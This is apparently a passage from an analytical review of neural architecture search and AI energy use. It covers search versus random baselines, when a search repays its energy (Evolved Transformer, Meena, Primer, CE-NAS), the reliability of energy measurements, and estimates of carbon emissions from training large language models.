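Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to search spaces in which almost every design is good and to weight sharing, which ranks the designs badly. To separate the two causes, they used NAS-Bench-101, the benchmark with stored results for 423,624 designs. Rankings from shared weights correlated only weakly with the true ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.195). When the search programs could look up each candidate's true accuracy instead, NAO's chance of beating random sampling rose from 62 to 92 per cent and ENAS's from 7 to 90 per cent.

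This shows that the programs can learn from good information, but the percentages flatter them. With $r$ as the rank of the best design from ten searches, the published figures match this formula:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{423{,}624}\right)^{10}$$

That is the probability that the best result of ten searches beats ten designs drawn at random. The random baseline includes only ten designs, while each search can look up many more as it learns. A random search with the same number of lookups would be a much harder baseline to beat. In a new search space, the program would have to train each candidate separately instead of looking it up.

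Search also did better on a more specialised task in *NAS-FAS* (2020), which looked for networks that detect when someone holds up a photo or mask to fool a face-recognition system. A variant of DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces tested. The choice of space still had a large effect, and even the worst networks did reasonably well in the two spaces built around an operation designed for this task.

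More recent work has not settled the question. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, states that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. It attributes this to only a few settings usually mattering, so that a regular grid wastes trials on the others. This is a good argument against grid search, but it doesn't apply directly to evolution or DARTS, which learn from earlier results.

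*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* reports a direct comparison from 2026 of random search and evolution, in the search space that a language model builds around its own best network. The two methods performed about equally well, each winning on three tasks, apparently because the space contained so many strong designs. In AgentNAS, the starting network is part of the population, so a search that found nothing better could return that network and appear to have succeeded. To measure what the search itself contributed, the paper excludes the starting network and reports the best of the other designs, even if it was worse than the starting network.

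### Human work in the search space

Within a few years of the first famous architecture search, researchers had improved the search space and the training recipe so much that a network chosen without any search could be more accurate than the one that search had found. Zoph and Le's 2016 search took at least 11,200 GPU-days and found a network that misclassified 3.65 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images. An average random design from the later DARTS space misclassified 2.97 per cent.

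Some of that improvement came from earlier searches, but much of it came from manual design. Yang and colleagues tested which human decisions mattered by replacing the operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately inferior set. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so they credit the human-designed overall structure of the cells. The number of cells, also chosen by people, affected accuracy much more than which design was chosen from the space.

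Nobody can convert the work of manual design into kilowatt-hours, because the researchers did not record it. They rarely recorded the work of tuning the search programs either. Yang and colleagues found that reports of all eight methods they tested left out the time spent choosing settings. Li and Talwalkar say several methods probably need more than one run to find a good network, although their developers reported the time for only one. They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly. Their own figure for random search with weight sharing covers the settings they finally chose but leaves out four others they tried for CIFAR-10.

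Human choices also limit what a search can achieve. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) describes two popular search spaces, Zen-NAS and AutoFormer, that vary only settings such as the depth and width of a human-designed block, so a search in either space cannot find a new kind of block. CoAtNet, a hand-designed network, is still more accurate than the best known network in the AutoFormer space.

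A broader search space would give a program a better chance of finding designs that people had missed. Yang and colleagues call for such spaces, and accept that they would contain bad designs as well as good ones. Choosing well would then matter more, but the program would probably also have to train more candidates to find a good one.

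## Can a search save more energy than it uses?

A search can save more energy than it uses if people train the resulting design often enough or use it for one very large model. The search for the Evolved Transformer probably used less electricity than the design saved on a single Google chatbot, although the saving was likely smaller than Google reported. The design does not seem to have spread much further, and a later comparison found no general advantage in it. Researchers have since developed searches that favor low-energy designs or do their heaviest work when electricity is cleaner, but most of the reported savings come from simulations.

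### The break-even rule

A search repays its energy when

$$N \times E_{\text{saved}} > E_{\text{search}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people use the new design, and $E_{\text{saved}}$ is the energy each use saves compared with the design they would otherwise have chosen. A use can be a training run or a user's request to a finished model.

The Evolved Transformer search used 7.5 megawatt-hours. On the same second-generation TPUs, Patterson and colleagues calculate that training Transformer (big) for translation takes 40 kilowatt-hours, and that training an Evolved Transformer to the same accuracy takes 30. Each run therefore saves about 10 kilowatt-hours, so 750 runs save as much energy as the search used.

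The design reduces arithmetic by more than it reduces energy. It needs 36 per cent fewer operations, but TPUs running it perform only 24.0 trillion operations per second, compared with 28.8 trillion for the ordinary Transformer. On P100 GPUs the energy saving is 16 per cent. But P100s use so much electricity for this job that each run still saves 36 kilowatt-hours (185 instead of 221), and about 210 runs would save as much energy as the search used. A search makes up for its energy use in fewer runs when later users have less efficient chips.

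These figures include only the main search. The 18 trial searches that preceded it may have used eight times as much energy, which would raise the break-even point on TPUs from 750 runs to about 6,750.

The rule can also be written in terms of training runs:

$$N > R \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

$R$ is the search energy divided by the energy of training the new design once, and $s$ is the fraction of training energy the design saves. For the Evolved Transformer on TPUs, $R$ is 250 and $s$ is 0.25, which again gives 750.

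In 2022, Patterson and colleagues wrote that a search is a net environmental gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". That is far too optimistic for small translation models, but it holds when the search is small relative to the training that follows. The 2021 paper mentions one such case, a search for image models that took about as much computing as the final training. With $R$ at 1 and a saving of 25 per cent, three training runs would be enough to offset the search.

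They also argue that others often reuse published designs hundreds or thousands of times. As evidence, they note in the 2021 paper that programmers had copied the code for EfficientNet and EfficientDet, two families of image models developed with architecture search, more than 4,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is weak evidence, because a programmer who copied the code may have trained many models or none.

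A search can also save energy after training. Suppose training accounts for 10 per cent of a model's lifetime energy and answering requests for the other 90. A design that doubled the training energy but used 20 per cent less per request would reduce the total by 8 per cent.

### The saving from Meena

Google's best example is Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights that it built on the Evolved Transformer. Training took 30 days on 1,024 third-generation TPUs, used 232 megawatt-hours and emitted 96.4 tonnes of CO2e. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the design saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the 3.2 tonnes that the search for it emitted.

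The saving is an estimate, because nobody trained a version of Meena with the ordinary Transformer. By this calculation, that version would have emitted 144.9 tonnes, and the Evolved Transformer reduced that by 33 per cent. The translation results that Patterson and colleagues cite show a saving of only 25 per cent. Even that may be too high for Meena, because it comes from second-generation TPUs and Meena was trained on the third generation. On third-generation TPUs, according to a footnote, the Evolved Transformer took 0.37 days and the ordinary one 0.44, a saving of 16 per cent in time. If both designs used about the same power, the energy saving was also about 16 per cent.

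The table shows what each percentage would mean for Meena. The last column adds the trial searches, which bring the total to about 29 tonnes.

| Assumed saving | CO2e saved (tonnes) | Relative to the main search | Relative to all the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Google's figure) | 48.5 | 15 times | 1.7 times |
| 25% (translation, second-generation TPUs) | 32 | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 16% (translation, third-generation TPUs) | 18 | 6 times | 0.6 times |

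In every row, the design saves more energy than the main search used, and a saving of just over 3 per cent would have been enough. With the trial searches included, Meena alone offsets the energy used only if the design saved at least 23 per cent.

All three rows are based on the assumptions that a percentage measured on translation models also applies to a chatbot about 20 times larger, and that Google would have kept training an ordinary Transformer until it was as good as Meena. If Google would instead have stopped after the same 30 days and accepted a slightly worse chatbot, the design improved the chatbot but saved no electricity. A more efficient design can also encourage people to train more models, which is known as the rebound effect.

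### Whether the advantage carried over

A design can save energy widely only if it works outside the project that produced it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) at Google tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* for the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other proposed changes, most of them designed by hand. They rebuilt every variant in the same software, trained each one on general web text, and tested it on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They also trained each variant separately on English-to-German translation, the task used in the search that produced the Evolved Transformer.

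Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. A few new architectures helped, including two that replace the usual attention calculation and several that use only part of a large network for each word. The Evolved Transformer was not among them. Narang and colleagues write that all the other architectures "generally performed poorly". Because they kept either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly equal across the models, a more efficient design should have produced better results.

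The test was hard for the Evolved Transformer. The researchers compared it with a Transformer that already included two later improvements, and they trained every variant with the same settings, which may have suited some designs badly. They kept the settings fixed because a change that helps only after careful tuning is less useful to others. They also asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version of their technique was correct.

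The results fit what developers did. Narang and colleagues observe that the most widely used language models of the time were only slightly modified versions of the 2017 Transformer. Of the five large models whose emissions Patterson and colleagues calculated, they credit only Meena with a saving from the Evolved Transformer, even though three of the other four also came from Google, where the design was easily available. The other four used 1,576 megawatt-hours in total, and a 16 per cent saving on that would have been more than 30 times the energy used by the main search.

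### Primer

David So, who led the Evolved Transformer search, later led a search for models that predict text. That search used 6.2 megawatt-hours and produced a design called Primer. According to Patterson and colleagues, Primer matches the quality of the original Transformer and trains 4.2 times as fast. *Primer* (2021), the paper on the search, is more cautious. It reports that the design needed less than half the computing to reach the same quality on the task used in the search, and that the gains were equally large with other software, training methods and data.

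If Primer does halve the energy of training, training a Primer model saves as much electricity as it uses, so 6.2 megawatt-hours of such training would offset the search. For a model that would otherwise need as much electricity as GPT-3 (1,287 megawatt-hours), a saving of half a per cent would be enough.

The developers also looked for the parts of Primer that others could adopt most easily. After tests in two sets of software, they recommended two changes, together called Primer-EZ. One adds a small filter to the attention layers that combines each word's numbers with those of nearby words. The other squares the output of the ReLU, a step inside each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero.

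An outside team, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), tested the squaring in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. They compared a standard language model with 1.2 billion weights to 19 modified versions, all trained with the same data and settings. The squared version averaged 48.8 per cent on 12 tests, compared with 48.3 per cent for the standard model. That difference is larger than the usual variation between training runs, but with 19 comparisons, some differences of this size are likely to arise by chance. After a strict correction for this, only two of the changes had a significant benefit. Squaring was not one of them, though a looser correction would include it.

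This only weakly supports Primer's large savings but does not refute them, because the Tencent team left out the filter and measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training instead of the energy needed to reach a given accuracy.

### Energy as a second goal

The Evolved Transformer search ranked its candidates only by how well they predicted translations, so any energy saving was a by-product. Other searches aim for both low energy use and high accuracy. Usually no single design is best at both, so the program looks for the Pareto front, the set of designs for which any gain on one measure would mean a loss on the other. A person then decides how much accuracy to give up for a given energy saving.

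In *EC-NAS*, Bakhtiarifard, Igel and Selvan (2022) created a benchmark for comparing such searches. They added an estimate of the energy needed to train each design to the stored results of NAS-Bench-101. Measuring every design would have taken far too much electricity, so they measured a sample on one type of GPU and trained a small neural network to predict the rest.

They report that a balanced design needed about 70 per cent less training energy than one found by searching for accuracy alone, and was 1 per cent less accurate. Another design saved about 32 per cent at nearly the same accuracy. The table gives the average results of ten runs for their evolutionary method and for random search.

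| Method | Most accurate design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 94% accuracy, 0.62 kWh | 92% accuracy, 0.07 kWh |
| Random search | 94% accuracy, 0.41 kWh | 89% accuracy, 0.07 kWh |

Evolutionary search found the better-balanced design, which was 3 points more accurate for the same energy. But when accuracy was the priority, random search found designs that were just as accurate and used a third less energy.

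Bakhtiarifard and colleagues looked up these values, so the searches themselves used almost no electricity. A real search would have to train its candidates, and training 1,000 of them at 0.07 kilowatt-hours each would use 70 kilowatt-hours. Choosing evolution's balanced design over its most accurate one saves 0.55 kilowatt-hours per training run, so it would take about 130 runs to save as much energy as the search used.

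### How reliable the energy figures are

A search that ranks designs by energy needs accurate measurements. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) checked a similar benchmark, EA-HAS-Bench, by training 500 networks from its search space on an Nvidia H100. They compared readings from a power meter connected to the server with those from Nvidia's monitoring tool.

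The two had a correlation of 0.99 for complete training runs, but only 0.64 for single passes through the data. The tool was supposed to take ten readings per second, but in 39 per cent of the passes it returned ten or fewer in about 12 seconds. The low correlation for single passes matters because many searches save energy by judging candidates after only a few passes. When Kocher and colleagues read the same sensor through the software library that the tool is built on, the correlation rose to 0.99. The benchmark's creators had probably used that library for their original data, so the fault may affect only people who run the published code.

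Despite the high correlation, the monitoring tool consistently reported less energy than the meter. Code Carbon, a popular program for estimating emissions, was up to 10.3 per cent too low for the whole server. It came that close partly by luck, because it put the memory's power use at 750 watts instead of the actual 12, which offset most of the power used by equipment it did not measure.

That unmeasured equipment used about 800 watts, while the GPU used between 146 and 305. A design that halves the GPU's power but takes just as long to train may therefore save only a small part of the server's energy. The GPUs' share would be larger in normal use, because this server had four GPUs and the main test used one.

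Designers sometimes use the number of weights as a stand-in for energy use instead of measuring power. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) show in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* how this can fail. They made an image network's filters move across the picture in larger steps, which reduced its energy use but left the number of weights unchanged.

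### Measured savings

Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues also provide a rare break-even point based on measured energy, although for a setting rather than an architecture. Their program, ECOpt, searched for the most efficient batch size for Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion weights. The batch size is the number of requests the model processes at once. Increasing it from 1 to 831 made the model 38 times as efficient and saved 13.95 joules per token. The tuning used 18.61 watt-hours, which the savings offset after 4,802 tokens, roughly the length of a long article.

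The result depends heavily on how efficient the original setting was. Processing one request at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, and a busy service would already group its requests. If the original setting had been only 10 per cent less efficient than the best one, the same tuning would have taken about 1.6 million tokens to save as much energy as it used.

They used the same program for a small architecture search on CIFAR-10. The search trained 200 networks in 61 minutes and found seven that offered the best combinations of accuracy and energy use. The most accurate of these classified 76.1 per cent of images correctly and processed 20.1 images per joule. The next most accurate classified 73.9 per cent correctly and processed 21.0 images per joule.

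Based on the hardware's rated power, the search probably used no more than 0.9 kilowatt-hours. Choosing the second network over the first saves only about 0.002 joules per image, so if the search used the full 0.9 kilowatt-hours, the second network would have to process roughly 1.5 billion images to save that much energy. The search also improved accuracy.

### Searching when electricity is cleaner

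CE-NAS, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, reduces the emissions of the search itself. It combines weight sharing with training candidates separately, which uses more energy. Every hour, it predicts the carbon intensity of the local grid and divides its GPUs between the two methods accordingly. It mostly uses weight sharing to find promising designs when carbon intensity is high, and trains more of those designs separately when it is lower.

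A small neural network makes the decision based on the carbon forecast, the amount of CO2 the search may still emit, the number of designs tested so far and a score for their quality. During training, its reward depends on how much the designs improve and how much carbon the search emits.

On one benchmark, a search that trained every candidate separately emitted up to 7.22 times as much carbon as the lower-carbon methods. CE-NAS emitted the least, and its designs scored only about 0.4 per cent lower than those from the separate-training search. On a second benchmark, training every candidate emitted more than 3.76 times as much carbon as CE-NAS. Weight sharing alone emitted less than either but found worse designs.

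These savings are simulated. Zhao and colleagues took accuracies and training times from stored results, assumed that every GPU always used the same power, and applied records of California's grid from July 2021. They left out the energy used by the forecasting and scheduling programs, which they consider negligible.

Cleaner electricity can explain only part of the reduction. In the grid data that Zhao and colleagues plot, carbon intensity stays between about 200 and 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, so moving all the work from the dirtiest hour to the cleanest would cut emissions by a factor of less than two. Most of the 7.22-fold reduction must come from training fewer candidates, which would save energy at any time of day.

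Running work where electricity is cleaner can reduce emissions more than waiting for a cleaner hour. Patterson and colleagues estimate that emissions vary by a factor of five to ten depending on location. CE-NAS does not move work between locations, because sending large amounts of data over the internet also causes emissions, and these are difficult to estimate.

Zhao and colleagues also ran CE-NAS without stored results, training real networks. Their CIFAR-10 comparison includes DARTS:

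| Method | GPU-hours, including final training | Reported CO2 | CO2 per GPU-hour | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 50.4 | 34.0 lb (15 kg) | 0.68 lb | 2.76% |
| CE-NAS | 228.6 | 38.5 lb (17 kg) | 0.17 lb | 2.16% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the emissions of CE-NAS are comparable to those of weight-sharing methods. But CE-NAS used 4.5 times as many GPU-hours as DARTS, and their totals are similar only because the comparison assigns CE-NAS a quarter as much carbon per GPU-hour. The plotted grid data vary too little to explain the difference in rates. The GPUs may have used less power during CE-NAS, but the comparison gives no power measurements. At the rate per GPU-hour used for DARTS, CE-NAS would have emitted about 154 pounds (70 kilograms).

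The networks and their accuracy are real, but the carbon saving is an estimate. Even if the estimate is correct, running a search when the grid is cleaner does not reduce the electricity it uses, so the resulting design must still save as many kilowatt-hours to offset the search.

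## How much carbon does training a large model emit today?

The final training run of a leading language model now probably emits tens of thousands of tonnes of CO2e. Estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, range from about 73,000 to 154,000 tonnes. Most such figures come from outsiders because developers rarely publish how much electricity they used.

Even the largest of these runs uses only a tiny share of data centres' electricity. But training emissions have grown quickly since 2022, when researchers at Google forecast that they would level off and then fall.

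### Estimating a run from its operations

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 10,000 V100s for about 15 days. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes. OpenAI had measured the power, speed and PUE, but the estimate uses an American average for carbon intensity. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, is almost the same size but emitted about 25 tonnes, based on its developers' energy logs. They trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear, which probably explains much of the difference.

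GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many, is a useful benchmark for recent models. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Suppose it reaches 40 per cent of that and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. With 0.35 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the calculation is:

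$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

$$69 \text{ million h} \times 1.4 \text{ kW} \approx 97 \text{ GWh}$$

$$97 \text{ GWh} \times 0.35 \text{ kg per kWh} \approx 34{,}000 \text{ tonnes}$$

That is 62 times GPT-3's emissions for 320 times the arithmetic, mostly because an H100 does far more work per kilowatt-hour than a V100.

All these inputs are uncertain. *The Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Training Keep Rising Evidencing Rebound Effect* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) compared reported GPU-hours with the number of operations for 100 models and found that chips typically reached about 27 per cent of their peak speed. The assumptions in the research group Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 work out to 1.28 kilowatts of power per H100, or 1.7 if the chips always ran at their full rating. The carbon intensity matters most. It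 is about 0.20 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in California, judging by figures in Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, and 0.49 for gas-fired power. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Electricity (GWh) | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 34,000 |
| Chips reach 27% of peak speed | 144 | 50,000 |
| 1.28 kW per chip | 89 | 31,000 |
| 1.7 kW per chip | 118 | 41,000 |
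| California's grid (0.20 kg) | 97 | 19,000 |
| Gas-fired power (0.49 kg) | 97 | 48,000 |
| The cleanest national grids (0.02 kg) | 97 | 1,900 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 | 3,400 |

The three pessimistic inputs together give 86,000 tonnes, while lower power and California's grid together give 18,000. So even an outsider who knew the exact number of operations could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Newer chips would lower the whole range. Masley estimates that energy efficiency improves by about 40 per cent a year, so chips two years newer would use roughly half the electricity.

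Outsiders usually have to guess the number of operations too, and their guesses seem to have been too high for at least one company. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this count includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

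On the assumptions above, most of Anthropic's 2026 models each emitted less than 34,000 tonnes in training. This ceiling is rough because Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Google, whose efficiency may differ. It may not apply to other companies, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

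### Figures for particular models

The next table lists the figures for some well-known models and what each is based on.

| Model | Year | CO2e (tonnes) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 552 | Measured power, assumed carbon intensity |
| BLOOM (open research project) | 2022 | 25 | Developers' energy logs |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 5,184 to about 15,000 | Outside estimates |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 8,930 | Disclosed |
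| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2024 | 20,400, including 18 months of use | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 72,816 to 154,000 | Outside estimates |
| Most Claude models (Anthropic) | 2026 | Below about 34,000 | Calculated from a disclosed limit on operations |

The Mistral figure, which Willison quotes from the company, cannot be compared with the others because it combines training with use.

Two estimates of the emissions from training GPT-4 are close only because differences in their assumptions cancel out. Morand and colleagues assume 57 million GPU-hours on A100s, the generation before the H100, and calculate that training used 32.8 gigawatt-hours. On the average American grid, that comes to about 12,000 tonnes, and making the hardware adds about 3,000. Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen's estimate, cited by Masley, is 12,456 to 14,994 tonnes. It excludes hardware manufacturing and assumes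 much more electricity (51 to 62 gigawatt-hours) on California's cleaner grid.

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual report, gives 5,184 tonnes for the same model. Masley attributes the gap between this and Ludvigsen's figure mainly to carbon intensity, but the Stanford estimate is probably based on less electricity as well. With Ludvigsen's figure for electricity use, 5,184 tonnes would require a carbon intensity of 0.08 to 0.10 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, less than half of California's.

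For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from 246 million H100-hours. It based that number on what xAI had said about its previous model, Grok 3, and on an assumption about how much the company had scaled up. It then took three-quarters of each chip's rated 700 watts, multiplied by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, and applied a PUE of 1.2:

$$246 \text{ million h} \times 700 \text{ W} \times 0.75 \times 2.03 \times 1.2 \approx 315 \text{ GWh}$$

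Epoch AI rounds this to 310 gigawatt-hours. The data centre in Memphis ran mainly on mobile gas turbines, so Epoch AI assumed emissions of 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and got 154,000 tonnes. It warns that the number of GPU-hours is very uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

Stanford's 2026 report gives a figure of only 72,816 tonnes, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. If the power came from gas, that figure would imply about 149 gigawatt-hours of electricity, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI's electricity estimate is right, it would imply a carbon intensity of about 0.23 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, well below that of gas. Epoch AI's own carbon intensity fits what is known about the site better, but its electricity estimate could easily be too high.

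Masley uses Grok 4's training run to estimate the emissions of other current models. That run would have emitted about 115,000 tonnes on the average American grid and 62,000 in California. Allowing for smaller runs too, he suggests 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes for a typical leading model. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this range is too high for most of the company's models, because Masley based it on what he calls probably the largest training run to date.

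### What the final run leaves out

Most of these figures cover only the final training run. Masley cites an Epoch AI estimate that developing a leading model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The median would raise the 34,000 tonnes in the example to about 75,000. The proportions for Olmo 3, whose developers recorded all their experiments, would raise it to about 190,000.

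The median of 2.2 probably counts only work that led to a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that a company's whole research programme uses many times as much computing as its final training runs.

Morand and colleagues attribute 23 per cent of the average model's footprint to making the hardware, with a range from 12 to 58 per cent. The share is highest where electricity is clean. According to Masley, BLOOM's total roughly doubled to 50 tonnes when its developers included hardware and other indirect emissions.

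### Adding up thousands of open models

A few very large models account for a big part of training emissions. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the 5,227 open models in their study emitted about 60,000 tonnes up to August 2025, give or take 24,000. Llama 3.1 405B alone accounts for about a seventh of this. Both estimates for Grok 4 are higher than the total for all 5,227 models.

Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by the quality of the evidence. The shares below include duplicates that they later removed.

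| Tier | What the developer published | How they estimated emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details such as the chips, GPU-hours or operations | From the electricity, checked against the operations | 11% |
| 2 | Part of this, for example only the operations | Using typical values for what was missing | 40% |
| 3 | Little beyond the size of the model, or nothing | From the size, or the average for similar models | 49% |

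To test the lower tiers, they hid information they had and repeated the estimates. Nine out of ten estimates changed by at most a factor of about 1.2 in the second tier and about 2 in the third.

They also compared their estimates with published emissions for 292 models. About 74 per cent were within a factor of two of the published figure and 82 per cent within a factor of three. These percentages exclude the most extreme errors, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Estimates can be far off even for large models. They estimated 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, while Meta reported 1,900.

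Published emissions figures can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of the 338 figures they found. One developer reported 5,380 tonnes for a model with 7 billion weights, almost ten times as much as GPT-3, although training it took about a hundredth of the operations. Another reported 0.04 grams, which is about as much as running one GPU for one second would emit.

The total underestimates emissions from all training because it omits failed runs and every closed model, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Annual emissions from training the open models in the study rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025, roughly a 90-fold increase in four years. Because the study includes only models that people still downloaded often in 2025, it probably misses some older ones and overstates the growth.

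### Training compared with use

Developers train a model once, but its users may send it billions of requests. Running a trained model to answer them is called inference. Nvidia once estimated that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work, and Amazon's cloud division claimed 90 per cent. Both figures, which Patterson and colleagues quoted in 2021, describe workload or demand rather than measured electricity.

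Google's own measurements gave inference a lower share, about three-fifths of the energy, with training using the other two-fifths. Patterson and colleagues measured all the company's machine learning, including research and testing, during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, Morand and colleagues cite a study in which training caused between 20 and 35 per cent of the data centres' impact, again less than inference.

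Answering users' questions can consume as much electricity as a model's final training run within months. Masley puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If each of them asked three questions a day, at Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per question, the answers would use about 0.8 gigawatt-hours a day and match the 97 gigawatt-hours of a 10²⁶-operation run in four months. The real time could be much shorter because long coding sessions use far more electricity than short questions. A model with few users might never use as much electricity answering questions as its final training run did.

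The final run is also small compared with a large developer's total computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At full power, they would use 97 gigawatt-hours in 51 hours, and as much electricity as the whole Grok 4 run in about a week. The rest of the year's electricity goes to inference, experiments and other training.

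All data centres used about 1.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that Wang and colleagues cite. World consumption is roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres used about 390 terawatt-hours. The Grok 4 run used less than a thousandth of that, and a hundred runs of 10²⁶ operations each would use about 2.5 per cent. Most data-centre electricity therefore goes to uses other than these training runs, many of them unrelated to AI.

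### The forecast that emissions would shrink

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would "at first plateau and then shrink" during the 2020s. They made the prediction on the condition that everyone in the field adopted four practices:

| Practice | What changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A more efficient architecture | 5 to 10 times |
| Machine | Chips designed for machine learning | 2 to 5 times |
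| Data centre | A cloud data centre with less overhead | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Location | A place with cleaner electricity | 5 to 10 times |

The first three reduce electricity use by up to 100 times, and adding the fourth reduces emissions by up to 1,000 times. Patterson and colleagues compared training the original Transformer on P100s in an average data centre in 2017 with training Primer on fourth-generation TPUs in 2021. Energy use fell by a factor of 83 and emissions by a factor of 747. The chips contributed a factor of 13.7 to the energy saving, Primer 4.2 and the data centre 1.4.

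Their other example is GLaM, a Google language model from 2021 that has seven times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses only 8 per cent of them for each word or word fragment. It gave better results than GPT-3 with 2.8 times less energy. Google trained it in Oklahoma, where the carbon intensity was about a fifth of the American average, so emissions were 14 times lower.

These examples show that training a model of a given quality can become much cleaner. The forecast also required the amount of training to grow more slowly than efficiency. As evidence, Patterson and colleagues relied mainly on Google's records, in which machine learning used between 10 and 15 per cent of the company's energy in each of the three years. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a steady share meant that machine learning used more energy. The share could also have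 risen substantially without leaving that range.

Patterson and colleagues had better support from data centres in general, whose electricity use worldwide rose by only 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018 while their computing capacity rose by 550 per cent. Part of this efficiency gain came from moving work out of small, inefficient data centres into large ones. Companies had moved only 15 to 20 per cent of their workloads to the cloud by 2021, so Patterson and colleagues expected further savings.

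Since then, training runs have grown much faster than chip efficiency. Training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 16 times as much carbon as training GPT-3, and training Grok 4 emitted between 130 and 280 times as much. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Even with chips becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, the electricity used per run would roughly triple annually. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some recent runs were smaller than this trend implies.

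The total capacity of data centres can be estimated without guessing about individual training runs. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. These figures include inference, so they do not separate out the growth that came from training. The IEA expects data centres to use 2.8 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than double their share in 2024.

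xAI's use of gas turbines went against the advice on location, so one could defend the forecast by saying that developers did not meet its condition. But even at the carbon intensity Google had in Oklahoma, 0.088 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a 310-gigawatt-hour run would emit about 27,000 tonnes, or 49 times as much as GPT-3.

Two of the four savings are also hard to repeat. A data centre with a PUE of 1.10 can save at most another 9 per cent of its electricity by eliminating all its overhead. A developer who has already moved to a very clean grid has little to gain from moving again. After these two savings, only better models and chips can offset further growth.

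Epoch AI writes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and that computing cannot keep growing at the present rate without major economic changes. Training emissions could therefore still level off before 2030, though the limit on spending might then matter more than the four practices.

### Whether efficiency itself caused the growth

The rebound effect is one explanation for why efficiency gains did not reduce the total. When computing takes less electricity, it becomes cheaper, and people may use more of it. Suppose new chips halve the electricity needed for each operation. If developers then do twice as much training, they use as much electricity as before, and if they do three times as much, they use 50 per cent more.

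Morand and colleagues looked for this effect in a database of notable AI models. They could estimate the GPU-hours for 234 of the 897 models, using the training time and number of chips for 131 and the number of operations for the rest. They then calculated electricity use and the emissions from both electricity and hardware. Energy use and emissions per model rose exponentially on average between 2012 and 2025, even though chips also became exponentially more efficient. This growth occurred in both image and language models.

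To test whether cleaner electricity could have stopped the rise, they also reduced the carbon intensity in their calculations by 25 per cent every year from 2019. Emissions per model still rose, even though this amounts to a cut in carbon intensity of more than 80 per cent by 2025.

The results from Morand and colleagues show that efficiency did not stop the growth. The researchers say the results also show that rebound is widespread, but the results do not show that efficiency caused the growth. Developers also trained larger models because these worked better, competitors were doing the same, and investors gave them more money. Separating these causes would require an estimate of how much training companies would have done if chips had not improved.

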